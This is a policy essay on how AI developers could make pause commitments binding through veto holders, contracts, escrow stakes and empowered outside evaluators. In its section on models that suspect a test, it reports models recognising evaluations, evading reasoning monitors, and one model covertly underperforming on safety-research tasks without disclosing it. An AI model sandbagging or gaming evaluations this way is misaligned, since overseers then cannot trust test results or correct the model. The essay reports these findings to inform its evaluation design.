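The developer also needs enough money to survive the veto. Sharma suggested that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay and work out which computing bills would continue. Anthropic can better withstand a delay since its listing. Zinner put the proceeds at about $117 billion, which more than covers its commitments for the next year. But some of its funding may depend on growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding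 to revenue targets, although Google has since provided part of its financing by buying shares. If a halt makes the developer miss such a target, its trustees will hear that the halt is about to bankrupt the company.

Members of the body also need protection from removal. As a governor of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke had a fixed multi-year term and the president could have dismissed him only for cause, whereas he needs reappointment every year as an Anthropic trustee. His fellow trustees decide, which is much safer than leaving it to management, but a single longer term would remove the need for reappointment. The agreement could allow dismissal only if a court finds misconduct or incapacity. If the trustees leave a vacancy open for more than 60 days, an outside body such as a university or a scientific academy could fill it.

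### Halting unless the veto holder consents

Most vetoes require the holder to act, so a release goes ahead if the trustees are uninformed, divided or short of members. A developer can reverse this default with a charter that prohibits release, or training beyond a set point, until the veto holder consents in writing.

The change would give management different incentives. Under the usual rule, a developer gains by telling trustees late and leaving seats empty. If it needs their consent, it will want every seat filled and every trustee fully informed, because any missing document delays it. Anthropic's board seat would probably not have stayed empty for five months if the company had needed its occupant's consent to release a model.

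A timid or obstructive trustee could paralyse the company. Trustees get little credit for approving a safe model and a great deal of blame for approving a dangerous one, so they may refuse too often. A deadline helps. Trustees might have 30 days from receiving a complete file to consent or to refuse with written reasons. If they miss the deadline, the decision should pass to a named substitute, such as an outside evaluator. Silence should not count as consent, because the company could then proceed without independent approval. Consent should also be required only for large steps, not for every minor update.

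### When staff and investors overrule the board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had the legal power to dismiss him. No investor had a seat on the board, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as a kind of donation.

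Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

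The directors gave way because almost all the employees would otherwise have left, not because a court or stockholder overruled them. A veto holder that halted a valuable training run could face the same threat, especially if most employees' wealth was in the company's shares.

The comparison has limits because the board had dismissed a popular leader and barely explained why, whereas a veto holder could publish a test result and leave the chief executive in place. Some employees would support a halt that the company had promised them in advance, and a developer could encourage this by protecting their pay and the dates when they receive their shares. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A body that hears about important decisions so late will struggle to make a convincing case to staff.

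Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible partly because Microsoft had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. A developer could reduce the risk of staff continuing halted work at an investor by suspending investors' licences to any model under a halt. California does not generally enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the researchers could still leave, but they would have to start again without the weights.

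## Contracts, bonds and stakes the developer would forfeit

A developer can also promise to pause in a contract with an outside party. Neither side can change the contract alone, and if the developer breaks it, the other side can sue.

Whether a contract to pause would be enforced depends largely on who the other party is. A bank or a large customer could afford the lawyers, but a bank wants its loan repaid and a customer wants the next model, so both would have reasons not to enforce it. A charity created to enforce the promise would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need its own money, technical staff and a right to inspect the developer's records.

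### What makes the promise enforceable

For a contract to exist, the charity must give the developer something in return, which lawyers call consideration. For instance, it could agree to review the developer's safety tests and keep the results confidential. Courts rarely ask whether such an exchange is equal in value.

A charity that gives nothing in return for a promise may still be able to use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that enforces a promise when someone foreseeably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Windfall Clause* that, under an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to donate to charity binds even without proof that anyone relied on it, though California and New York do require some reliance. A developer's promise to pay a charity if it continues training might count as a promise to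 donate, although a promise to stop training does not.

A contract can also give rights to people who did not sign it. *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk* (McCormick, 2023), a Delaware court decision, sets out the rules. An outsider must show that the parties meant to benefit him, as a gift or to settle an existing obligation, and that this was a material part of their purpose. The parties can change or cancel the contract without his consent until his rights vest, but not afterwards. Crispo, a Twitter stockholder, had sued Musk for trying to back out of buying the company, and later claimed $3 million in legal fees. He lost that claim because he either had no rights under the contract or had none that had vested. A pause contract should therefore name its beneficiaries and make their rights vest on signing.

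### An order to stop, or only damages

The usual remedy for a broken contract is enough money to put the other party where it would have been if the developer had kept its word. If that party were a charity, it would struggle to prove that three weeks of forbidden training had cost it anything. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, warns that a judge may treat a speculative loss as no loss. Breaking the contract and paying damages could then be cheaper for the developer than keeping it.

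The same difficulty strengthens the case for a court order, because judges order performance when money would not be an adequate substitute. They are also more willing to forbid an act than to compel one. In 1852 an English court would not make the soprano Johanna Wagner sing at the theatre that had engaged her, but it forbade her to sing at a rival theatre. A pause is a promise not to do something, so it is well suited to an order forbidding the act.

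Twitter's own case against Musk suggests how quickly a court can act. The company sued on 12 July 2022, four days after Musk tried to cancel the purchase, and the court scheduled a trial for October. Musk gave in before the trial began and completed the deal on the original terms. Three months is very fast for a dispute of that size, but a developer could finish a training run in that time. The charity would need a temporary order within days, and the contract should give it the evidence to get one.

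English courts will not order a company to break a contract with someone else who acted in good faith. If a developer had already sold access to the forbidden model to a customer who knew nothing of the pause, the charity might get only damages. Publishing the pause contract would make it harder for a customer to claim ignorance.

### The rule against penalties

The parties could avoid arguing about losses by fixing the damages in advance. Courts accept this if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the harm, but they refuse to enforce one that is meant to punish. English courts strike out a clause if its burden is "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in performance.

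This is awkward for a pause commitment because the stake has to exceed what the developer gains by cheating, which has little to do with what the charity loses. Twitter's merger agreement had a similar problem, since it made Musk liable for the premium that stockholders would lose if he backed out. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Lost-Premium Damages in M&A Should Be Legal* (2024), the court in Crispo's case considered such terms illegal penalties because the premium would never have gone to the company. Delaware's legislature then amended its merger law to allow them, but the amendment would not help a pause contract, which is not a merger agreement.

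A better approach is to make a payment *to* the developer depend on the pause. *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (Traynor, 2024) shows how this works. The financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald paid departing partners in instalments over four years, on condition that they did not compete with it. Six partners left for competitors, and the firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each. A lower court found the condition unreasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision. The law firm Paul Hastings quotes the court's key distinction, which is that the term set a condition the partners had to meet before the firm owed them anything, rather than penalizing a breach.

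A developer could copy this by irrevocably giving money to a trust that would return it only if the developer kept the pause. The court stressed that the partners were sophisticated and that Delaware's partnership statute favours freedom of contract, so a judge might still treat a developer's deposit as a disguised penalty. But some of the withheld payments came from accounts holding units the partners had bought, which makes the case more similar to a developer's deposit. In December 2024 the same court extended its reasoning to share awards at LKQ, a car-parts company. Developers could therefore probably make their executives' unvested shares depend on keeping a pause.

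The parties could instead describe the $6.8 billion as the price of training past the trigger. That avoids the penalty rule because a developer that pays and keeps training breaks no promise. But the court order would no longer be available, since a judge will not forbid what the contract allows.

### The windfall clause

The closest published AI proposal concerns profits. Under a windfall clause, a developer agrees in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested rates that rise with a company's share of world output:

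| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second band and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third, or $488 billion. Assuming a 1% chance that the company ever earns that much, and that it would then owe the same amount every year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. They discounted by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.

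The low expected cost is central to the legal argument. Delaware's courts let directors make donations that could reasonably benefit the company, and they judge the decision by how it looked at the time. The 2020 report compares the clause with the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax but were worth far less when granted. Stockholders would generally have three years from signing to challenge the clause.

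This argument is weaker for directors who sign a pause contract, because the trigger may be close. Anthropic has already determined that it meets its own threshold for highly capable models. On the other hand, two points favour signing early: a developer can avoid forfeiting its stake by pausing, and a public benefit corporation has more freedom to accept the lost profit.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether competitors in an AI race would sign a windfall clause. In the model, companies gained from signing in a wide range of scenarios, signed more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals were. This is encouraging, but a pause costs a company money while it could still lose the race, whereas a windfall clause costs it money only after it has won.

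A company might also try to evade the clause by selling the valuable AI to a company outside it. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that this would not help, because the sale price would count as profit. The law student's critique describes how the buyer could get round this by paying the seller's stockholders directly in its own shares. A companion piece, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start and adding duties of good faith, so that a court can more easily recognise such a deal as a breach. A pause contract needs the same protection against the sale of a half-trained model.

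### Catastrophe bonds

Newer proposals are modelled on hurricane insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors yearly interest. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. Part of the interest rate would depend on an independent index of safety practices, so that careless developers would pay more.

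The article estimates the interest at 10–14% of the sum invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. That is much less than $20 billion, an amount that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers feasible for insurers to cover entirely or mostly. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) make a similar proposal for misbehaviour by current systems.

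Catastrophe bonds would do little to enforce a pause. They pay out after a disaster, when it is too late to stop training, and the investors bear the loss instead of the developer. Risky developers pay higher interest, which gives them some reason to be careful, but this depends on someone measuring the risk well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that catastrophe bonds cannot replace the work of setting standards and auditing companies against them.

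### Mines and nuclear reactors

Governments have long made companies put up money before they start something hazardous. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine. The regulator bases the amount on the cost of having someone else restore the land, and releases the bond in stages as the company does the work.

Bonding for coal mine clean-up has failed where regulators accepted promises in place of money. Several states let financially strong companies "self-bond", or guarantee the clean-up with only their own credit. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, Wyoming held $411 million of its self-bonds and settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Outside guarantees later replaced the self-bonds, but for a time the state had very little protection. Bonds backed by money can also be too small. The environmental group Appalachian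 Voices estimated in 2021 that restoring modern coal mines in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, while the bonds held for that work totaled about $3.8 billion.

Money set aside to dismantle nuclear power stations can also become inadequate over time. Britain has a separate fund for seven stations that EDF owns. Its National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the estimated cost of dismantling them had almost doubled since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. The government put £5.1 billion into the fund in 2020 and expected to add another £5.6 billion. A developer's stake could become inadequate much faster, because its gain from breaking a promise to pause grows with its revenue.

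There is good evidence that bonds change behaviour when real money is at stake. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds. Under the rule, small producers caused less environmental damage and pumped less oil and gas. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better records.

### Sustainability-linked bonds

A company that sells a sustainability-linked bond pays its lenders more interest if it misses an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel sold the first in 2019. It borrowed $1.5 billion and agreed to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest, or $3.75 million a year, if renewable sources made up less than 55% of its generating capacity at the end of 2021.

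Enel met that target but missed a later one. In 2023 it emitted 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour instead of the promised 148, partly because Italy had asked it to burn more coal during the gas crisis. Missing the target raised the interest on roughly €10 billion of bonds by a total of about €25 million a year. Enel's ordinary profit that year was about €6.5 billion.

A penalty of that size is unlikely to change a large company's plans. Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon found that early issuers saved more, on average, from lower borrowing rates than they could lose by missing their targets. World Bank researchers found that some issuers reduced the penalty further by setting late target dates or keeping the right to repay the bond early. Whether the higher interest ever causes a company to cut emissions is still uncertain, since issuers may have planned the cuts anyway.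 Lenders also have little incentive to hold the company to its target, because they earn more when the company misses it.

### A $6.8 billion stake in escrow

No frontier developer has publicly posted money that it would lose by breaking a pause. Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's current pause on releases in an essay, Eadicicco reported. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains voluntary commitments.

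The design below is therefore hypothetical. It uses the $6.8 billion calculated earlier as the penalty that would cancel the gain from one quarter's cheating.

1. The developer gives $6.8 billion to an irrevocable trust at a bank that has not lent to it. Every quarter it tops up the trust to 40% of its latest quarterly revenue, the same proportion as $6.8 billion of $17 billion.
2. Once an outside evaluator certifies the trigger, the developer must stop the training runs that the contract describes.
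3. An enforcing charity can allege a breach. Three arbitrators whom neither side employs rule within 30 days. If the developer withholds its training records, they must rule against it.
4. For each week of forbidden training, counted from the first day, the bank pays out a thirteenth of the stake, or $523 million.
5. The money goes in equal shares to 200 charities named in the contract. The enforcing charity recovers its costs and nothing more.
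6. After five years without a breach, the developer gets its money back. It receives the interest every year in the meantime.

Holding the stake in escrow makes punishment more likely, because nobody has to collect the money from the developer. The earlier calculation divided a gain of $3.4 billion by 0.5, roughly the product of a 70% chance of detection and a 70% chance of punishment, to get a break-even stake of $6.8 billion. If escrow raised the chance of punishment to 95%, the product would be 0.665 and the break-even stake would fall to about $5.1 billion ($3.4 billion ÷ 0.665), so a $6.8 billion stake would exceed it by a reasonable margin.

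The yearly cost depends on how the developer provides the stake. Rijo reported that Anthropic pays 9% on notes that finance its chips. If the developer borrowed at that rate and the trust earned 4% on government debt, the stake would cost the 5% difference, or $340 million a year. That is about 0.5% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The 4% return and the bank's fee in this table are assumptions.

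| Form of stake | Yearly cost | Who loses the $6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed cash in escrow | $340 million | The developer |
| Bank guarantee at a 1.5% fee | $102 million | The bank at first, then the developer if it can repay |
| Catastrophe bond at 10–14% | $680 million to $952 million | Investors |

The bank guarantee is cheapest because the developer keeps its cash. But the bank would probably want collateral from a loss-making developer, which would reduce the saving.

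### Where the design could fail

*Someone may profit from a false alarm.* If one charity would receive the whole $6.8 billion, a 1% chance of persuading the arbitrators would be worth $68 million to it. With 200 recipients, each would get at most $34 million, and the same chance would be worth $340,000. The enforcing charity gains nothing from winning, so it may not investigate unless its budget is guaranteed. America's False Claims Act instead rewards private enforcers with 15–30% of what the government recovers. On this stake, that would be more than $1 billion, enough to attract many weak claims.

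*The parties may agree to waive the terms.* Because the charities' rights are vested, the developer needs the consent of all 200 to do this. That follows Schelling's advice to bet with many people at once. State attorneys general, who supervise charitable gifts, could also object to a settlement for too little money. The drawback is that a single charity could block a sensible correction to a badly written trigger. The contract could let the arbitrators approve changes to technical definitions, but not for a trigger that has already occurred.

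*The developer may go bankrupt.* Its creditors could recover the stake only if the conditions for returning it were met, so they would have some reason to want the pause kept. But a bankruptcy court can undo certain transfers made in the two years before the filing, and it can let a company abandon a contract and leave the other side with a claim for damages. A developer should therefore fund the stake while it is clearly solvent. If it waits until it is in trouble, the charities may end up in the same position as Wyoming when Alpha went bankrupt.

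After 13 weeks of forbidden training, the developer has nothing left in the trust to lose. The enforcing charity should therefore seek a court order in the first week instead of relying on the payments.

*The gain from breaking a pause may be too large for any stake to deter.* At its closing price of $88.91 and with about 17 billion shares, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. Suppose breaking a pause would decide who leads the industry, and the lead is worth a tenth of that value, or $151 billion. If the chance of being caught and punished were 50%, the stake would have to exceed $302 billion. Even at 90%, it would have to exceed $168 billion, more than the roughly $117 billion Anthropic's listing raised. With a smaller stake, the developer would forfeit the money and keep training unless a court, a veto holder or a government stopped it.

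## Letting outside evaluators decide when the threshold is crossed

The charter clause and the escrow contract both depend on an outside evaluator to report that a model has met the trigger. Developers already work with outside evaluators, but give them much less power than either arrangement would. An evaluator can have four degrees of power over a developer, which differ in what happens when the two disagree.

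| The evaluator can | If the developer disagrees | Where this exists |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | It ignores the advice, and the public may never know | Testing by METR and government institutes |
| Publish a dissent | It goes ahead and puts up with the criticism | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Certify | It can't go ahead until the evaluator is satisfied | Airliners |
| Decide with binding effect | It has to pause, and can appeal | Some financial contracts |

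### Advice before a release

METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation all test frontier models before release, but they have relied on developers agreeing to take part. Access used to be scarce. In 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. For 2026, METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists two exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

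Developers have good reason to welcome a list of weaknesses they can fix, but they will be more tempted to ignore advice that would cost them a quarter's revenue.

### Published dissent

Under its current policy, Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people it assigns may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise anything as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But Anthropic does not have to wait for their comments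 or act on them.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

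Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Neither review is known to have delayed a model.

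### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted evaluators to check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.

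In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The six-member team has company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The rest of METR's staff are walled off from the work.

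The METR team can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic can demand redactions in agreed categories and decides whether a passage falls into one of them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. METR can tell the public how much access it had. The announced terms do not let it stop a training run or a release.

METR began a detailed study of Anthropic in August, before Amodei's commitment and on weaker terms, which let Anthropic decline individual requests and redact anything that was not public. Over 11 weeks, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic said in a public report in August that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026)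 states that Anthropic called a speed-up above twofold plausible in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator.

Outside readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Its Responsible Scaling Officer acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

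In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. This is correct about METR's power to stop a model. But six embedded evaluators with access to internal systems make it much harder to skip a pause in secret, and when a breach is more likely to be detected, a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. Embedded evaluators therefore help a great deal with detecting a breach, but very little with the other tests of a binding promise.

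### Certification and binding decisions

No frontier developer is known to have given an outsider either of the stronger powers, certification or binding decisions about the threshold. A certifier controls whether the developer can proceed at a fixed point, such as a release. An evaluator with binding authority can also determine during a training run that the threshold has been crossed.

Airliners need certification before they carry passengers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a similar system for AI, in which a qualified third party would have to test models and the government could block dangerous ones. But certification can go wrong. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

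Financial markets already have a way to make binding decisions about whether a trigger has been met. A credit default swap pays its buyer if a borrower defaults, so the buyer and seller often have opposite interests in whether a default has happened. Since 2009, committees of ten dealers and five investors have decided this for the whole market. A decision needs 80% of the votes, and if the committee falls short, three outside experts decide. In March 2012, a committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring counted as a default, and sellers owed about $2.5 billion. Committee members may hold swaps themselves, which is a serious conflict of interest, but the system still works, largely because everyone agrees in advance on a narrow question and on who will answer it.

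### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators with any of these powers need tests that measure the danger described in the trigger. That danger has become harder to measure because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI also found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, that model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

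A model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 test cases, but says it suspects a test in 960 of them. If all 1,000 cases were informative, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage was below 0.3%. If only the other 40 are informative, that limit rises to about 7%. Even 7% may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those 40 cases without saying so.

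Tests of ability are more reliable because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, but it may still underperform on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as capabilities research, but only about 10% when the work was framed as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The model would have crossed a pause threshold of 13% when the work was framed as capabilities research, but not when it was framed as safety research.

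Abilities can also appear too suddenly for an early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the UK institute's hardest simulated company network. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A mistake in the set-up had given the models extra starting access, and a developer facing a costly pause would use this kind of flaw to dispute the result.

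For now, pause triggers should probably depend on what a model can do with its safeguards off, as measured by people trying hard to draw out its full ability, with a wide margin for error. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that Anthropic's models were safe mainly because of what they could not do, most of the reason for thinking them safe disappears as their abilities grow. Embedded evaluators can add evidence from outside the tests, such as logs of how a model behaves in the company's everyday work.

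### How a delegated decision could work

A developer that wants an evaluator's finding to bind it has to settle the procedure before there is anything to argue about.

The threshold should be worded so that two competent teams applying it would get the same answer. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of progress that is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, a phrase lawyers could dispute for months. A more precise trigger would be that the model, with safeguards off, breaks into a specified test network in at least three of ten attempts. The wording also has to cover the software that lets the model act as an agent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that better agent software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reported. Narrow tests miss unexpected dangers, so the contract could also let the evaluator start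 a short pause over a serious danger that the contract does not list.

When the evidence is uncertain, whether a developer has to pause can depend on who bears the burden of proof. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's models had recently improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose Anthropic had to pause once the rate had doubled. On this evidence, it could continue if the evaluator had to prove that the rate had doubled, but would have to stop if Anthropic had to prove that it hadn't.

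The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. If a needless pause costs C, and continuing past a real threshold causes expected harm H that a pause would have prevented, then pausing is cheaper whenever the probability of having crossed it is above

C ÷ (C + H)

If C is the $3.4 billion from the earlier example and crossing the threshold would cause a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer should pause when the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches about 3%. If only one crossing in ten would lead to the catastrophe, H falls to $10 billion and the figure rises to 25%. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but both figures are well below the 50% that a civil court would use, so "a realistic possibility" is a better standard for starting a pause than "more likely than not".

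When tests are inconclusive, the developer should have to prove that the threshold has not been crossed, since it has the model, the data and most of the experts. Otherwise it would gain from vague tests and missing records. Once a pause has begun, the developer should have to show that its safeguards work before it resumes.

*Time limit.* British construction law offers a useful model. An adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide a dispute, and both sides must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator overturns it. A similar limit would be tight for evaluating AI. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, took two months and asked more than 70 follow-up questions when it reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report, according to 春夏冬. Evaluators who already work inside the company could move faster. The developer should not release the model or train it further while evaluators decide, or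 the finding may come too late to matter.

The pause should stay in force while the developer appeals, as rulings do in construction disputes. Three experts from other organisations could have 14 days to decide whether the evaluator misread the trigger, made a serious error in a test or had a conflict of interest. They should see all the evidence, including anything the developer has kept from the public. They should not reconsider every scientific judgement, because the developer would then have less reason to take the first decision seriously.

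### When the audited company pays

An evaluator with binding power will face far more pressure to please the developer than one who only advises. The best evidence on that pressure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting factories to choose and pay their own private environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described a two-year experiment in which they randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system.

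Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

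The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. An evaluator of AI models also has a public reputation to protect, which a small auditing firm in Gujarat may not have had. But the factories' auditors were that wrong even though they were measuring smoke with standard instruments, and an evaluator who has to interpret ambiguous tests has even more room to be generous to the developer.

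METR avoids the most obvious problem, financial dependence on developers, because it is funded by donations, though companies do give it free access to their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that its work also relies on good relationships with developers, and that this had influenced how it designed a pilot assessment. For example, it let companies drop out silently. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

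Anthropic pays directly for its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said it would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue, at the third-quarter rate, would raise $68 million a year. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a levy of that size on a few developers could support several evaluators. The fund could assign evaluators to developers at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

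Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and the examiners' agencies can give it orders. The law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Anthropic's arrangement would be much stronger with the same protections.

Even bank examiners sometimes fail to act on problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. A pause contract can reduce this risk by making the pause automatic once the evaluator finds that the threshold has been crossed.

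### Objections to handing over the decision

Critics can fairly object that a private group nobody elected should not be able to cost a company billions. Company executives are not accountable to the public for these decisions either, and they have more to gain from a lenient one. The evaluator may also withhold approval too often, as trustees with a veto might. The contract can limit the evaluator's power by having the developer write the threshold and requiring the evaluator to publish its reasons and face an appeal. A developer might also use the evaluator's approval as an excuse after a disaster, so the contract should state that approval does not reduce the developer's liability. This fits Anthropic's statement that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

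The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. A team of six is tiny compared with a frontier developer, and developers can offer good evaluators far more money. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so evaluators could concentrate on the largest training runs and borrow staff from government institutes. Evaluators with full access are also an attractive target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes no sensitive information was lost. Working on the developer's premises and computers, as the METR team at Anthropic does, reduces that risk.

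Giving evaluators binding power could also leave them less well informed. Anthropic's employees may speak less freely to METR if a casual remark could stop their project. A developer could instead have embedded evaluators investigate and publish, and have a separate panel make the binding decision from a formal file. The panel would not know the company as well, but the embedded team could tell it if the file left out anything important.

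A deeper objection is that the science is not ready. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, argued that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) called for evaluators to produce and publish much more evidence first, partly so that other scientists could judge the evaluators. She is persuasive about broad questions, such as whether a model would try to escape human control. But someone still has to decide whether to continue, and at present the developer does so with the same immature science and a financial interest in the answer. Evaluators could start by making binding decisions about abilities they can already test fairly well, such as breaking into computer networks. On the broader questions, they could publish any dissent until the methods improve.

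## Checking that training has really stopped

Once an evaluator finds that a model has met the trigger, the developer has to stop doing something that outsiders can't see. It could obey, or it could announce a pause and keep training in a data centre that it says is serving customers. An inspector therefore needs evidence for three claims:

1. The developer is not carrying out a large training run.
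2. The developer is not improving its models in smaller steps, through short training runs, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked) or the production of data for later training.
3. The developer has not moved the work to rented chips, another company or another country.

The first claim is the easiest to check, because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Smaller steps are harder to check because they need far fewer chips. Inspectors also can't measure undisclosed chips.

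### Why the same chips serve customers and train models

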